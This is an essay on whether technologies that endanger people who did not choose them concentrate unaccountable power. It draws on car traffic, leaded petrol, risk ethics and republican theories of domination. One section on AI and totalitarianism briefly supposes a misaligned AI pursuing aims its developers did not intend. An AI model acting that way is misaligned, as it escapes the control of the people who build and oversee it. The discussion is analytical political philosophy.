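# Do Technologies That Harm Non-Adopters Concentrate Unaccountable Power? AI Risk and the Totalitarianism Analogy

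## What is being claimed about technologies that harm people who did not choose them?

Some technologies harm people who never chose to use them. Factory smoke drifts over the houses of people who bought nothing from the factory, and bombs fall on people who had no part in building them. A recurring argument in the politics of technology holds that such technologies also shift power towards the people who build or run them, and that nobody can then hold those people to account. If this process goes far enough, according to the argument, the result deserves to be called totalitarian. Different versions of this argument now appear on several sides of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI).

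A woman who owns no car and crosses a city street on foot is a non-adopter, a person who has not chosen to build, buy or use a technology but whom it can affect. The term describes her position at the crossing, and she may put somebody else in that position if she borrows a car on Saturday. The driver's purchase gives him speed and comfort but exposes her to some of the danger. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), a count by the association of state highway safety offices, projects that drivers in the United States struck and killed 6,732 people on foot in 2025, 7% fewer than the year before. A companion release, GHSA's *US Pedestrian Deaths Fall Third Straight Year*, puts the cost of those deaths at nearly $94 billion.

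Deciding what a street is for is a form of power. Before 1920, according to the historian Peter Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, American pedestrians crossed wherever they wished, and law and custom backed them. By 1930, a group of automotive interests that called itself "motordom" had redefined the street as a place for vehicles, where pedestrians were restricted. If that left fewer people deciding a matter that affected everyone on the street, it concentrated power. Power is unaccountable when its holder need not give reasons to those affected and they cannot correct, sanction or remove the holder. Concentrated power can still be accountable, as when a mayor has sole charge of the traffic lights but voters can remove her. Whether a technology is useful is a separate question from whether its maker's power is accountable. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* asks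 readers to set aside whether ChatGPT is useful and look instead at the "unaccountable power" of OpenAI, the company that makes it.

### Four kinds of harm

Non-adopters can come to grief in at least four ways:

- Physical spillover: a driver hits a pedestrian.
- Competitive loss: a streetcar passenger loses her line because enough of her neighbours have bought cars.
- Use as a weapon or a means of surveillance: police cameras with face recognition follow a man who does not even own a phone.
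- Exposure to a catastrophe: a family lives downwind of a reactor that has never had an accident.

The relation between the person who does the harm and the person who suffers it differs from case to case. The driver did not want to hit anyone. The car-owning neighbours did nothing directly to the streetcar passenger, and many economists would hesitate to call her loss an externality in the full sense if it reached her only through prices and demand. The cameras are meant to give their users power over the man, so an argument from harm to power needs few further steps. The family downwind may never be hurt, and whether the exposure wrongs them anyway is a question about domination. In republican political theory, domination means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. The Prindle Institute, in a comment on AI regulation, gives the standard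 example of a slave who has a permissive master but is still not free.

Real cases mix these kinds. The economist Michelle White (2002), in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, imagines a town of 1,000 vehicles with ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $10 if both vehicles are heavy, $15 if both are light and $25 if one is heavy and the other light. Crashes cost the town $150 a year when every vehicle is light. As households switch to heavy vehicles, the yearly cost rises to a peak of $190, when 40% of vehicles are heavy, then falls to $100 when all are. Households can drive up the cost without acting stupidly or wickedly, because anyone who keeps a light car faces more and more lopsided crashes and so has a reason to buy a heavy one. Pedestrians do not have that option. White treats people on foot and on bicycles as "ultra-light vehicles", so a real town never reaches the all-heavy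 stage where costs are lowest.

### The argument, and what would refute it

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People who build or use the technology impose a harm, or a risk of harm, on people who did not choose it.
2. Those who impose it gain by doing so.
3. The gain helps them resist control.
4. Power therefore concentrates in their hands.
5. At the limit, the result is totalitarian.

A technology's harm is imposed only if the people exposed did not agree to it and could not easily avoid it. Both conditions held for car traffic in American cities in the 1920s. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, estimates that traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, and about three in four of the dead in cities were pedestrians. They were using streets that people had always used. One newspaper reader complained of "the tyranny of the automobilist", so people were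 already describing the harm in political terms.

The argument requires a gain that adopters would lose if they stopped endangering others. It is not enough that they benefit, since people gain something from nearly every technology they take up. If adopters could remove the danger without losing anything, the second premise would fail. White's crash data from 1995 to 1999 show a gain of the required kind for light trucks (pickups and vans). Replacing cars with them led to about 3,700 additional crashes a year that killed someone outside the truck, and prevented 1,400 that would have killed someone inside it. SUVs prevented more fatal crashes for their own occupants (about 1,800) than they added for others (some 800), although several of the estimates behind those two numbers were not statistically significant.

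The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's more recent *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* reports that adding weight to a vehicle already heavier than average hardly improves protection for its occupants but still increases the danger to people in other vehicles. The manufacturer may gain from selling a very large truck even when the extra weight adds little to the owner's safety, and the manufacturer probably matters more to an argument about power.

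A counterexample to the third premise would be a case in which courts or legislatures restrained adopters who had gained a great deal. American cities nearly provided one. Judges and juries mostly sided with pedestrians, and in 1923 a New York traffic judge said that driving was a privilege that the state could withdraw entirely. That same year, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a device that cut the engine at twenty-five miles an hour. Local car interests ran a campaign against it that Norton describes as "massive and well-funded", and voters rejected the measure, by seven to one according to a newspaper headline he cites.

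Later evidence on this premise is mixed. White found that American negligence law held drivers of heavy vehicles to the same standard of care as anyone else, and that the most common compulsory insurance minimum, $25,000, was far below the cost of a death. Resources' *Vehicular Brinksmanship* attributes the looser fuel-economy and body-design rules for light trucks largely to lobbying. But IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* credits a voluntary industry commitment, and then sturdier small cars, with making collisions between SUVs and cars much less one-sided. Pickups lagged, and in 2013–16 they were still two and a half times as likely as cars and minivans to be in a crash that killed the driver of a car or minivan. The voluntary commitment is also awkward evidence here, because it reduced the harm but left the companies free to withdraw it.

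A technology also does not by itself determine how much harm its owners get away with. The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs* reports that American pedestrian deaths have risen roughly 75% since about 2009. Most other wealthy countries are also full of cars but have seen no similar rise. The cause is in dispute, but federal researchers warned regulators in 2022 that the trend towards larger vehicles was endangering pedestrians.

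The fourth premise could fail because people who escape control may still have little power. It would be false of adopters who were too numerous or too divided to decide anything for anyone else. Americans had 55 million registered light trucks in 1999. Their drivers did not bear all the consequences of the danger they caused, but being safe from lawsuits is very different from making the rules. Motordom is a better candidate, because it was organised and rich and did change the rules. Whether it fits the premise depends on whether the public accepted the change freely. Norton denies that a democratic majority chose the motor city. Scott Bottles, a historian of Los Angeles whose reading Norton disputes, concluded that the public had decided in favour of the car. If Bottles is right, the rules changed without concentrating power very much.

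The last premise would fail if concentrated, unaccountable power could stay within its own field, and it often seems to. Authoritarian rule, meaning government without effective political competition, may leave much of private life alone, whereas totalitarian rule seeks control over all of social life, classically through an ideology, a single party, terror and a monopoly of communication. Motordom wanted the roadway, and it could conceivably have gained every roadway in the country without coming any closer to having a secret police. The argument therefore needs a mechanism by which "a great deal of power" becomes "totalitarian", and the reference to what happens "at the limit" does not supply one.

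### Mumford's two kinds of technics

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the American critic Lewis Mumford (1964) gave an early statement of the broader idea that some technologies suit free societies and others suit masters. By "technics" he meant roughly tools and the way people organise work around them. Democratic technics is small-scale production actively directed by the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. He traced authoritarian technics to around the fourth millennium B.C., when the first kings drilled thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies. This system was immensely productive but brittle, because it depended on people who could disobey. Automation removed that weakness. Mumford thought the builders of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers were restoring the old system in a stronger form, in which authority had moved from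 a visible king into the system itself, leaving nobody to confront.

In Mumford's account, power grows because the system shares out its goods, which is a different mechanism from the one in the five premises. He calls this a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have plenty of food, transport, medicine and entertainment, provided they ask for nothing that the system does not supply. The system also injures outsiders (he fears that it may poison people wholesale in order to feed them), but this injury is a result of the arrangement and does not explain why people put up with it. Mumford called the essay a warning, not a prediction, and admitted that it relied on interpretations that other scholars had yet to criticise properly. It covers five thousand years in a few pages and proposes no test. Langdon Winner later applied the idea to particular devices, such as the atomic bomb, which he thought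 required a centralised chain of command.

### Harm and concentration as separate questions

If power can grow by bribery as well as by injury, then harm to non-adopters and concentration of power should be measured separately. Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* makes a similar distinction between "anti-social" and "centralizing" threats from technology. Its anti-social threats include financial markets that have become too fast and far-reaching for democracies to hold to account, and its centralizing threats include surveillance from a single point. Sorting technologies by whether they harm non-adopters and whether they concentrate power gives four cells, each shown here with a provisional example.

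| | Concentrates power | Does not concentrate power |
|---|---|---|
| Harms non-adopters | Face recognition in the hands of a one-party state | Heavy pickups that millions of households buy separately |
| Does not harm non-adopters | An online service whose few engineers set the rules for billions of willing users | The pottery of Athens and the textiles of Damascus, both Mumford's examples |

Pickups, if the table classifies them correctly, endanger people who did not choose them without concentrating power, so harm is not sufficient for concentration. It is not necessary either, because the online service concentrates power without harming non-users. The other two examples fit almost any theory. They matter because they show that a technology can both harm non-users and concentrate power, or do neither, and anyone defending the claim has to explain which will happen.

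Because there are examples of all four combinations of harming non-adopters and concentrating power, the remaining claim is that technologies which harm non-adopters concentrate power more often than those which do not. This could well be true. A handful of striking cases cannot establish it, because people remember dramatic examples such as the bomb more easily than ordinary ones such as the lawnmower, and because a third factor, such as size, may cause both the harm and the concentration of power. Very large and expensive systems tend to have few owners, and they tend to hurt a lot of people when they go wrong.

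If the loss of a say itself counts as a harm to non-adopters, "concentration always comes with harm" becomes true by definition and therefore uninformative. The online service moves up a row, leaving the lower left cell empty. For the table to be a test of that claim, harm has to mean some injury, loss or danger besides the concentration.

### Three claims about AI and totalitarianism

In arguments about AI, the word "totalitarian" refers to three different things. One is the instrument claim, that AI could help people establish or keep totalitarian rule. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues directly that dictators could use advanced AI to watch their populations and entrench themselves, perhaps permanently. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* expresses a similar fear, warning of "postmodern totalitarianism". In both, the rulers are human and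 the AI does what they want.

The analogy claim holds that an uncontrolled AI, or the decision to build one at everyone's risk, resembles totalitarian rule. The uncontrolled AI is usually a misaligned one, a system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, so it may be doing what nobody wants. A company or a government decides to build it, so the tyrant in the analogy could be either the AI or its builder. The version about the builder is closest to the five premises above, since it begins with a risk that some people impose on others.

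The prevention claim is that the measures needed to prevent an AI catastrophe would themselves be totalitarian. It comes most naturally from critics of AI safety policy. *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an article in the newsletter From the New World, states the claim in its title and adds that nobody disputes it, which a title cannot establish. A person who accepts the claim has a reason to want fewer controls on AI, while the instrument and analogy claims usually serve as reasons for more. Proof that a police force can track dissidents with AI would not settle whether an AI that nobody controls resembles a party-state, or whether preventing such an AI would require one.

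## Does imposing a risk on people without their consent give someone power over them?

The argument from harm to power starts with a risk that some people impose on others, and it needs several more premises to reach a conclusion about power. Some philosophers think the argument could be much shorter. They argue that a person who can put you in danger whenever he likes already has power over you, even if the danger never leads to harm. On this view, a family living downwind of a reactor already has a complaint about power, even if the reactor has never had an accident.

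### Pettit on domination

The idea rests on the work of Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher who revived the Roman notion of freedom as not having a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) begins by defining interference. Another agent interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Making an option more likely to have bad consequences for you counts as replacing it. On that definition, a company that makes your street more dangerous has interfered with your walk to the shops even if nothing hits you, because it has replaced the safe walk you used to have with a riskier one.

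Pettit's example of domination is an employer who could fire a worker at will for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks only with the employer's permission. He thinks such power may be bad over any choice and is plainly objectionable over basic liberties such as communicating, associating with others or moving house. On his account, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The protection need not be perfect, and social norms may supply some of it where the law does not. Pettit also requires the dominator to be an agent, either a person or an organised group, who knows about the power. This requirement matters a lot when many people contribute to a harm.

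### The residents of Chandler

By December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka. The father told a reporter that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife said nobody had asked them whether they wanted to join a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, ask what the O'Polkas' complaint could be, given that no car had hurt them.

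Maheshwari and Nyholm take two conditions for arbitrary power from Pettit. The holder can use the power at will, without any independent circumstance that makes its use legitimate, and with impunity, meaning that the holder faces no significant penalty and need not justify the use to anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the companies testing in Arizona met both conditions to some degree. The companies had moved their trials from states like California to escape stricter safety rules. No law required anyone to consult the residents, and the technical side of the decisions made them hard for outsiders to contest.

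A lot depends on the phrase "to some degree". The companies could drive in Arizona because the state government let them, and voters could replace that government. Voters therefore had some control, though it was slow and indirect and would not comfort parents whose child had just had a near miss. The state's role also makes it less obvious who dominated the O'Polkas, the company that ran the cars or the state that had declined to regulate them.

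Maheshwari and Nyholm do not claim that every risk dominates. In their account an imposed risk does so in any of these cases:

- It makes the exposed person's safety depend on the will of whoever imposes it.
- It deepens a dependence that already exists.
- Imposing it is itself an exercise of arbitrary power over which safe options the person has.

People depend more on someone the harder it is to leave. A swimming coach exposes his pupil to some danger, but he does not dominate a pupil who can easily find another coach. No one dominates you when you take a risk on your own terms, either. Ms Carrion, an office cleaner, was in a much worse position. Early in the pandemic, her employers let her clean without telling her that she might be exposed to the coronavirus, and cleaners in her position kept working because they feared for their jobs.

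Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that equals can dominate each other, as when two drunk drivers head towards one another. The example is hard to reconcile with the impunity test, since drunk driving is a crime and drivers who are caught are punished. They seem to call it domination simply because each driver endangers the other at will. Pettit thinks that a mugger can dominate his victim, so he might accept the drunk driving example too. But anyone who takes both tests seriously could reply that "domination" is too strong a word for a wrong that lasts a few seconds.

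Ms Carrion's case is harder for an argument that infers power from harm, because her employers had power over her before the virus arrived. That power may have let them impose the risk, rather than the risk giving them power. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that an imposed risk can intensify existing domination or extend it into a new part of life, so that an employer who used to control a cleaner's paid hours now controls her health as well. This is plausible, but the risk then adds to power that came from another source. *Imposing Risks* (Kovner, 2018) had earlier suggested that putting people at risk can amount either to domination or to exploitation, meaning taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. Exploitation may describe Ms Carrion's position at least as well. Chandler could be similar. The company was able to test there because it had money, expertise and a friendly state government,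 and it would have had all three without endangering anybody.

Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk, at his own discretion and without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that if this is domination, it is wrong to that extent, but the benefits of letting people play outweigh the wrong. Yet earlier in the paper they write that a risk that creates a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible regardless of any benefits. It is hard to hold both positions. If benefits can outweigh domination, the Chandler residents' lack of a say doesn't settle the question by itself, because a company that expects its cars to save lives can argue that this benefit justifies the risk.

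### Other explanations of the wrong

Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog is wrong, but hardly because it deprives the dog of republican freedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination explains only some of the wrongs of imposing risk, and other philosophers explain these wrongs without mentioning power.

Harm cannot be all that is wrong with imposing a risk. Suppose a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never find out. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) rejects the idea that risk is a harm in itself, whether because it frustrates your preferences or because it sets back your interest in running your own life. She accepts that imposing a risk can have harmful effects, such as distress, but only in a narrow range of cases. You felt no distress because you slept through it, so your friend's act seems wrong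 but harmless.

Rights theorists would say that someone who imposes a risk on you without your consent violates a right, because you have a right that others not kill you and perhaps also a right that they not endanger you. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of violating a right can be and still count as a violation. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks that rights theorists have no good answer. A ban on every act with some chance of killing would make society impossible, but any cut-off looks arbitrary. As Nozick had seen, people who count even the theft of a penny as a violation set no minimum harm, so they have no obvious way to set a minimum probability.

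Nozick, and later David McCarthy in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), suggested that imposing a risk may be permissible if the person who imposes it pays compensation. For Nozick, full compensation meant leaving the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened, which is impossible if the victim has died. He also noted that some fear would remain even if everyone knew that victims would be fully compensated, because people fear the injury itself as well as going uncompensated.

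Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that allows the risk. They compare complaints one person at a time and do not add them up, so ten million small inconveniences never outweigh one death. This works well when the victims are known, but when they are not, contractualists disagree about whether to consider each person's position before the outcome (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). In a 2025 article on compensation in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, Richard Endörfer explores the difference through a case borrowed from Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Over his lifetime he has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane, and ten million people are in the same position, so about ten will be hit.

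Before the outcome is known, Jeb can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, which is a weak objection compared with everything travellers would lose without planes. *Ex ante* contractualists therefore permit the flights. Even before an accident, *ex post* contractualists know that somebody will almost certainly lose an arm. They give that person's complaint its full weight and oppose the flights unless he receives enough compensation.

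Endörfer challenges the *ex ante* contractualists on compensation. A scheme could give $500,000 to each injured person or fifty cents to everyone at risk. Both are worth fifty cents to Jeb beforehand, so he has no reason at that point to reject the fifty cents. If debris then takes off his arm, he is entitled to no further compensation on their view. Endörfer calls this callous. He considers replies that appeal to fear, aversion to risk and a general duty to help the injured, but none persuades him, mainly because a slightly larger advance payment would satisfy the same person.

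None of these explanations involves power. An *ex ante* contractualist could approve of the planes above Jeb's farm without caring who chose the route or whether Jeb could get anyone to move it. Someone who thinks the O'Polkas' main grievance was that nobody asked them will find this a serious omission.

### If everyone has a veto

Requiring everyone's consent is not practical either. Hansson points out that if risks required actual consent, anyone could veto other people's driving in their town or a neighbour's coal fire. Everyone could block everyone else, which he calls "a society of stalemates". One person like Jeb under each flight path would be enough to stop flying. Appealing to what people would have agreed to in an imagined fair negotiation does not help much, because they might follow different rules for dealing with risk, and nobody has shown that they would reach agreement.

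Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other considerations override it. He first rejects the rule that a greater benefit to anyone justifies a risk, because it allows one person to gain by endangering another. Requiring a greater benefit to the exposed person herself would stop nearly all traffic, since strangers' driving is of no use to her. So he allows exchanges of risk. I may expose you to my driving if you may expose me to yours, and you may live beside a factory whose product I use if I live beside one whose product you use. But this rule would still permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. He finally proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

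Whether Jeb's case passes depends on how widely someone draws the system. If the system is only air travel, he gets nothing from it, so the planes must go round him or the travellers must pay him enough that he benefits. If it includes all the risks that people in his society exchange, his horse and buggy may endanger motorists, and he may buy medicine from a factory that pollutes somebody else's valley. Jeb could then benefit overall, and he would lose his objection to the planes even though they still do nothing for him. If the airlines get to decide what the system includes, Jeb is back in the same position as the O'Polkas. Hansson calls the proposal preliminary and says that it needs further specification.

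Maheshwari and Nyholm propose amending the version in Hansson (2003), *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, to require that the system not involve domination. Taken literally, this brings the paralysis back, since they allow that ordinary driving may involve a little domination. Their practical suggestions are more promising. They want people exposed to a risk to have a part in the decision, the means to contest it and a way to hold the imposers to account. None of that has to amount to a veto. A resident who can force a hearing, get an answer and sometimes win has a share of the control, and in Pettit's theory control by the people subject to a power stops it from being arbitrary. People who don't benefit from the risk probably most need such a share, because the imposers have no reason to look after their interests.

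### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose a technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it every year. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year, whether 8,000 people die separately each year or there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a single event that kills everybody. The table below assumes a constant population.

| | Independent deaths | One event that kills everyone |
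|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | roughly 7,800 to 8,200 | none |
| Chance that anyone dies of it in a given year | practically certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Likely toll over a century | about 800,000 | none, but with a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies |

Standard risk analysis would rate the two risks as equal if it counted only these deaths and left out everyone who would have been born later. Hansson explains that this method works for things like seat belts because there are so many separate road accidents that chance evens out, and the policy with fewer expected deaths will almost certainly have fewer actual ones. This reasoning fails for a unique event. His example is nuclear war, a loss so large that it would not even out even if people used this method for every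 decision in the world. So the matching figures of 8,000 do not show that the two risks are equally acceptable, or which is worse.

Contractualists have difficulty with this comparison. *Ex ante*, the two columns are identical, because every individual has the same odds in both. *Ex post*, they are very different, but perhaps in the wrong direction. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. The independent deaths easily meet that standard, and since nobody can compensate the dead, his theory points towards a ban unless more people would be expected to suffer comparable harm without the technology than with it. The single event, at one in a million, falls far short of the standard, and Endörfer allows contractualists to discount such harms by their improbability. His theory could therefore restrict a technology that causes 8,000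 scattered deaths much more tightly than one with a small chance of killing everyone. He did not design it for such cases, and he confines his article to routine risks.

The two risks also leave people with different means of controlling whoever imposes them. The simplest difference is in compensation. At Jeb's rate, fifty cents a head for 8 billion people comes to $4 billion a year, the same as $500,000 for each of 8,000 families. If the deaths are independent, a fund could pay the families afterwards. The single event would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so compensation could only be offered beforehand, which is the kind Endörfer finds callous.

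Even if the deaths were independent, the fund would have to find the right families. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. Eight thousand extra deaths from common illnesses would be undetectable among the tens of millions of people who die each year. This problem would not arise if the technology killed people in a distinctive way, as falling debris does. Proof in court is a further obstacle. In the same issue of the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, Vishnu Sridharan describes American cases in which plaintiffs showed that exposure had at least doubled their risk.

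Recognisable deaths also make it easier to appeal. The relatives of the first few thousand victims can go to court or to the newspapers, and everyone still at risk has a reason to listen to them. Before a single catastrophe, objectors have only an estimate to argue about, and it usually comes from experts, some of whom may work for the people imposing the risk. Hansson points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger, so it is not irrational for a non-expert to distrust a very low estimate.

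Estimates are also much easier to correct when people die separately. If the true risk were two in a million, about 1,330 people would die each month instead of 670, and investigators would see the mistake within weeks as long as they could recognise the deaths. But suppose the engineers behind the single event were wrong by a factor of a thousand, and its true probability was one in a thousand a year. Fifty years without incident would still be 95% likely, almost as likely as if the engineers had been right, so a clean record of that length would give hardly any reason to believe them. Near misses could help reveal the error, but only if somebody knew what to look for and was obliged to report it.

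These differences matter for the impunity test. A person who imposes scattered risks may have to answer for them later, and that prospect may make him careful. Nobody can penalise him after an event that kills everyone, so he can only be controlled beforehand, by people who can inspect the work, refuse permission or stop it. If such people exist and act for those at risk, the exposure may not be domination, however frightening it is. Otherwise, the case for calling it domination is stronger than it was in Chandler, where a lawsuit would still have been possible afterwards.

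### When nobody decides

Much technological harm is not caused by any single person or group. In Michelle White's imaginary town, crashes became more harmful as one household after another bought a heavy vehicle, but no household chose the overall result. Did anyone dominate the people who still drove light cars?

Pettit would probably say that White's car buyers did not, as a group, dominate anyone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has objected that on Pettit's view domination must be everywhere, because everyone else in your society could in principle join forces and interfere with you. Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from what some agent might come to do. If a group exists and is able to interfere with you, it has power over you now. If separate people might one day form such a group, you have reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is, but nobody dominates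 you yet. He gives the example of a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a visitor if each of them knows that the others would back him up. The car buyers are only shopping and have no such understanding with one another.

Maheshwari and Nyholm say that their discussion should also apply to risks that arise from the "disparate actions of many individuals". This looks doubtful if they keep Pettit's requirement that only an agent can dominate. They could drop the requirement, and there is some precedent for that, since Hannah Arendt thought that bureaucracy, as "rule by nobody", could be tyrannical. But then it is hard to distinguish domination from mere danger. An earthquake endangers people without having power over them in any political sense, and there is no one from whom they can demand reasons.

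Keeping the requirement does not excuse everyone. A council that could lower the speed limit and a manufacturer that could build a lighter truck are both agents, and both know what they could do. But the manufacturer may be right that if it stopped selling its trucks, its rivals would sell the same trucks to the same people. It has power over its own share of the danger because it could still choose to stop, but it does not have power over the whole danger, and possibly no one does. An exposed person may then face a serious risk but little domination. If she needs someone to hold to account, her best hope may be a body that could control the total danger, such as a legislature, even though it endangers nobody directly.

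Pettit's distinction also limits what the moral argument can show about the future. If residents have no control over a company that is able to endanger them at will, the company dominates them now, even if it never hurts anyone and never grows. It might later acquire power over their jobs, their news or their government, but this is only a possibility *that* something will happen, and how likely it is is a factual question. The domination can just as easily end, as when a drunk driver who could have killed you is arrested the same night. In Chandler, the state could have tightened its rules the following year, or the company could have become too rich and too useful for any governor to refuse. The O'Polkas' complaint would have been equally good in both cases. The outcome would have depended on what the company gained from endangering people and whether it could use that gain to keep regulators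 away, and nobody can work that out from a definition of domination.

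## Do those who profit from a harmful technology escape control?

A company that endangers strangers usually gains by keeping regulators away, and the strangers would gain by calling them in. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large numbers make it harder for a group to get its way. This would help explain why the strangers can lose in a democracy, even though they normally far outnumber the companies.

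Suppose a product earns five firms an extra $200 million each and costs 300 million people $10 each. The firms gain $1 billion and everyone else loses $3 billion, a net loss of $2 billion. Suppose also that a $30 million lobbying campaign will succeed if nobody runs one against it. Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $170 million ahead. The public could fund its own campaign for ten cents a head and save $10 a head, an even better return, but each person decides only about her own ten cents. If her contribution raises the chance of success by one in 300 million, its expected benefit to her is about three millionths of a cent. And if enough other people pay, she keeps her $10 whether or not she contributes.

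Olson's dictionary entry on *collective action* (2008) describes two ways a group can get out of this trap. It can be small, like the five firms, or it can use "selective incentives", which reward or punish individuals depending on whether they have contributed. A trade union, for example, may make membership a condition of the job. Econlib describes another method, which Olson called the by-product theory, in which an organisation sells its members something they want and spends the profit on lobbying. Consumers have mostly failed to organise in these ways, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for their interests. Giberson (2010) points out that Olson's 1965 book is chiefly about how interest groups manage to organise at all, so the familiar slogan about concentrated benefits and dispersed costs describes the other side of the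 problem.

The example probably makes the victims look weaker than they are. Voting takes less effort than lobbying, and an ambitious politician may take up the cause of people who would never organise themselves. How the harm is distributed also matters. If the same $3 billion in harm consisted of 300 deaths, valued at $10 million each, 300 families would have a strong reason to fight, provided they knew what had killed their relatives. Olson's logic fits best when the harm is small for each person and hard to recognise.

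### Leaded petrol

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and a new company, Ethyl, soon took over the marketing.

Several people had already seen the danger. The historians Rosner and Markowitz found in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) that the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 to warn of "a serious menace to the public health", because he expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked DuPont, which was to manufacture the additive, whether anyone had considered this. Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. He had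 suffered from lead poisoning that year, according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*.

A Public Health Service official turned down a government study because it might take a year. General Motors then offered to pay the US Bureau of Mines to do one. In September 1923 the bureau was still fairly free to report its conclusions. By the following June it had agreed to send manuscripts to General Motors for comment, and two months later it granted Ethyl's request for the right to approve them. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in letters to one another, in case a newspaper got hold of them.

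In late October 1924, five of the 49 men who worked with the lead compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 fell severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and many other cities and states banned leaded petrol, New York for more than three years. Production stopped for over nine months in 1925. Olson's logic explains this stage poorly, because the deaths were sudden and strange, they plainly came from one plant, and the New York papers wrote about them day after day.

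The Bureau of Mines, however, cleared the fuel of causing slow poisoning through exhaust, in preliminary findings released the day after the fifth man died. A Harvard professor, Cecil Drinker, called the report inadequate. An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* defended the fuel's "complete safety". Rosner and Markowitz identify its author as Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was a consultant for Ethyl and secretly passed a labour group's criticisms to the government. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government recognised the danger. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, thinks he was right. In January 1926 a Surgeon General's committee reported that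 it saw no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, and sales resumed.

For the next forty years the industry was the main funder of research on lead and health, according to Bridbord and Hanson (2009), the two officials who drafted the first American rule limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* also reports that the industry could require scientists to get approval before publishing, and that the vast majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. In 1959 the Public Health Service let Ethyl raise the maximum dose of its additive by a third, though the Service's advisers regretted that nobody had carried out the studies proposed in 1926. An industry that supplies nearly all the evidence has less need to bribe or bully officials, because an honest official who reads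 that evidence will probably agree with the industry.

By then hardly anyone could avoid exposure. Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, puts the leaded share of American petrol at 90% between 1930 and 1976. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a survey of young American children in 1976–80 found that nearly 80% had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and 99.8% had more than 5. American health officials now act when a child's level reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

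McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per deciliter as small children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. National measurements began only in 1976, so they had to infer earlier children's levels from petrol sales, and their totals include lead from paint and other sources. Even so, the loss fits Olson's argument almost perfectly, because a few IQ points per person is enormous across a country, yet no child could ever prove that she had lost them.

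The industry lost its hold in about six years. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a clear duty to protect people from pollution. Scientists whom the industry did not pay were finding lead in roadside dust and in the blood of children who lived nearby. Bridbord and Hanson, just out of training, got the job because nobody else was available. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better salary, and a delegation assured the head of the agency that lead was an essential mineral. The industry warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one did.

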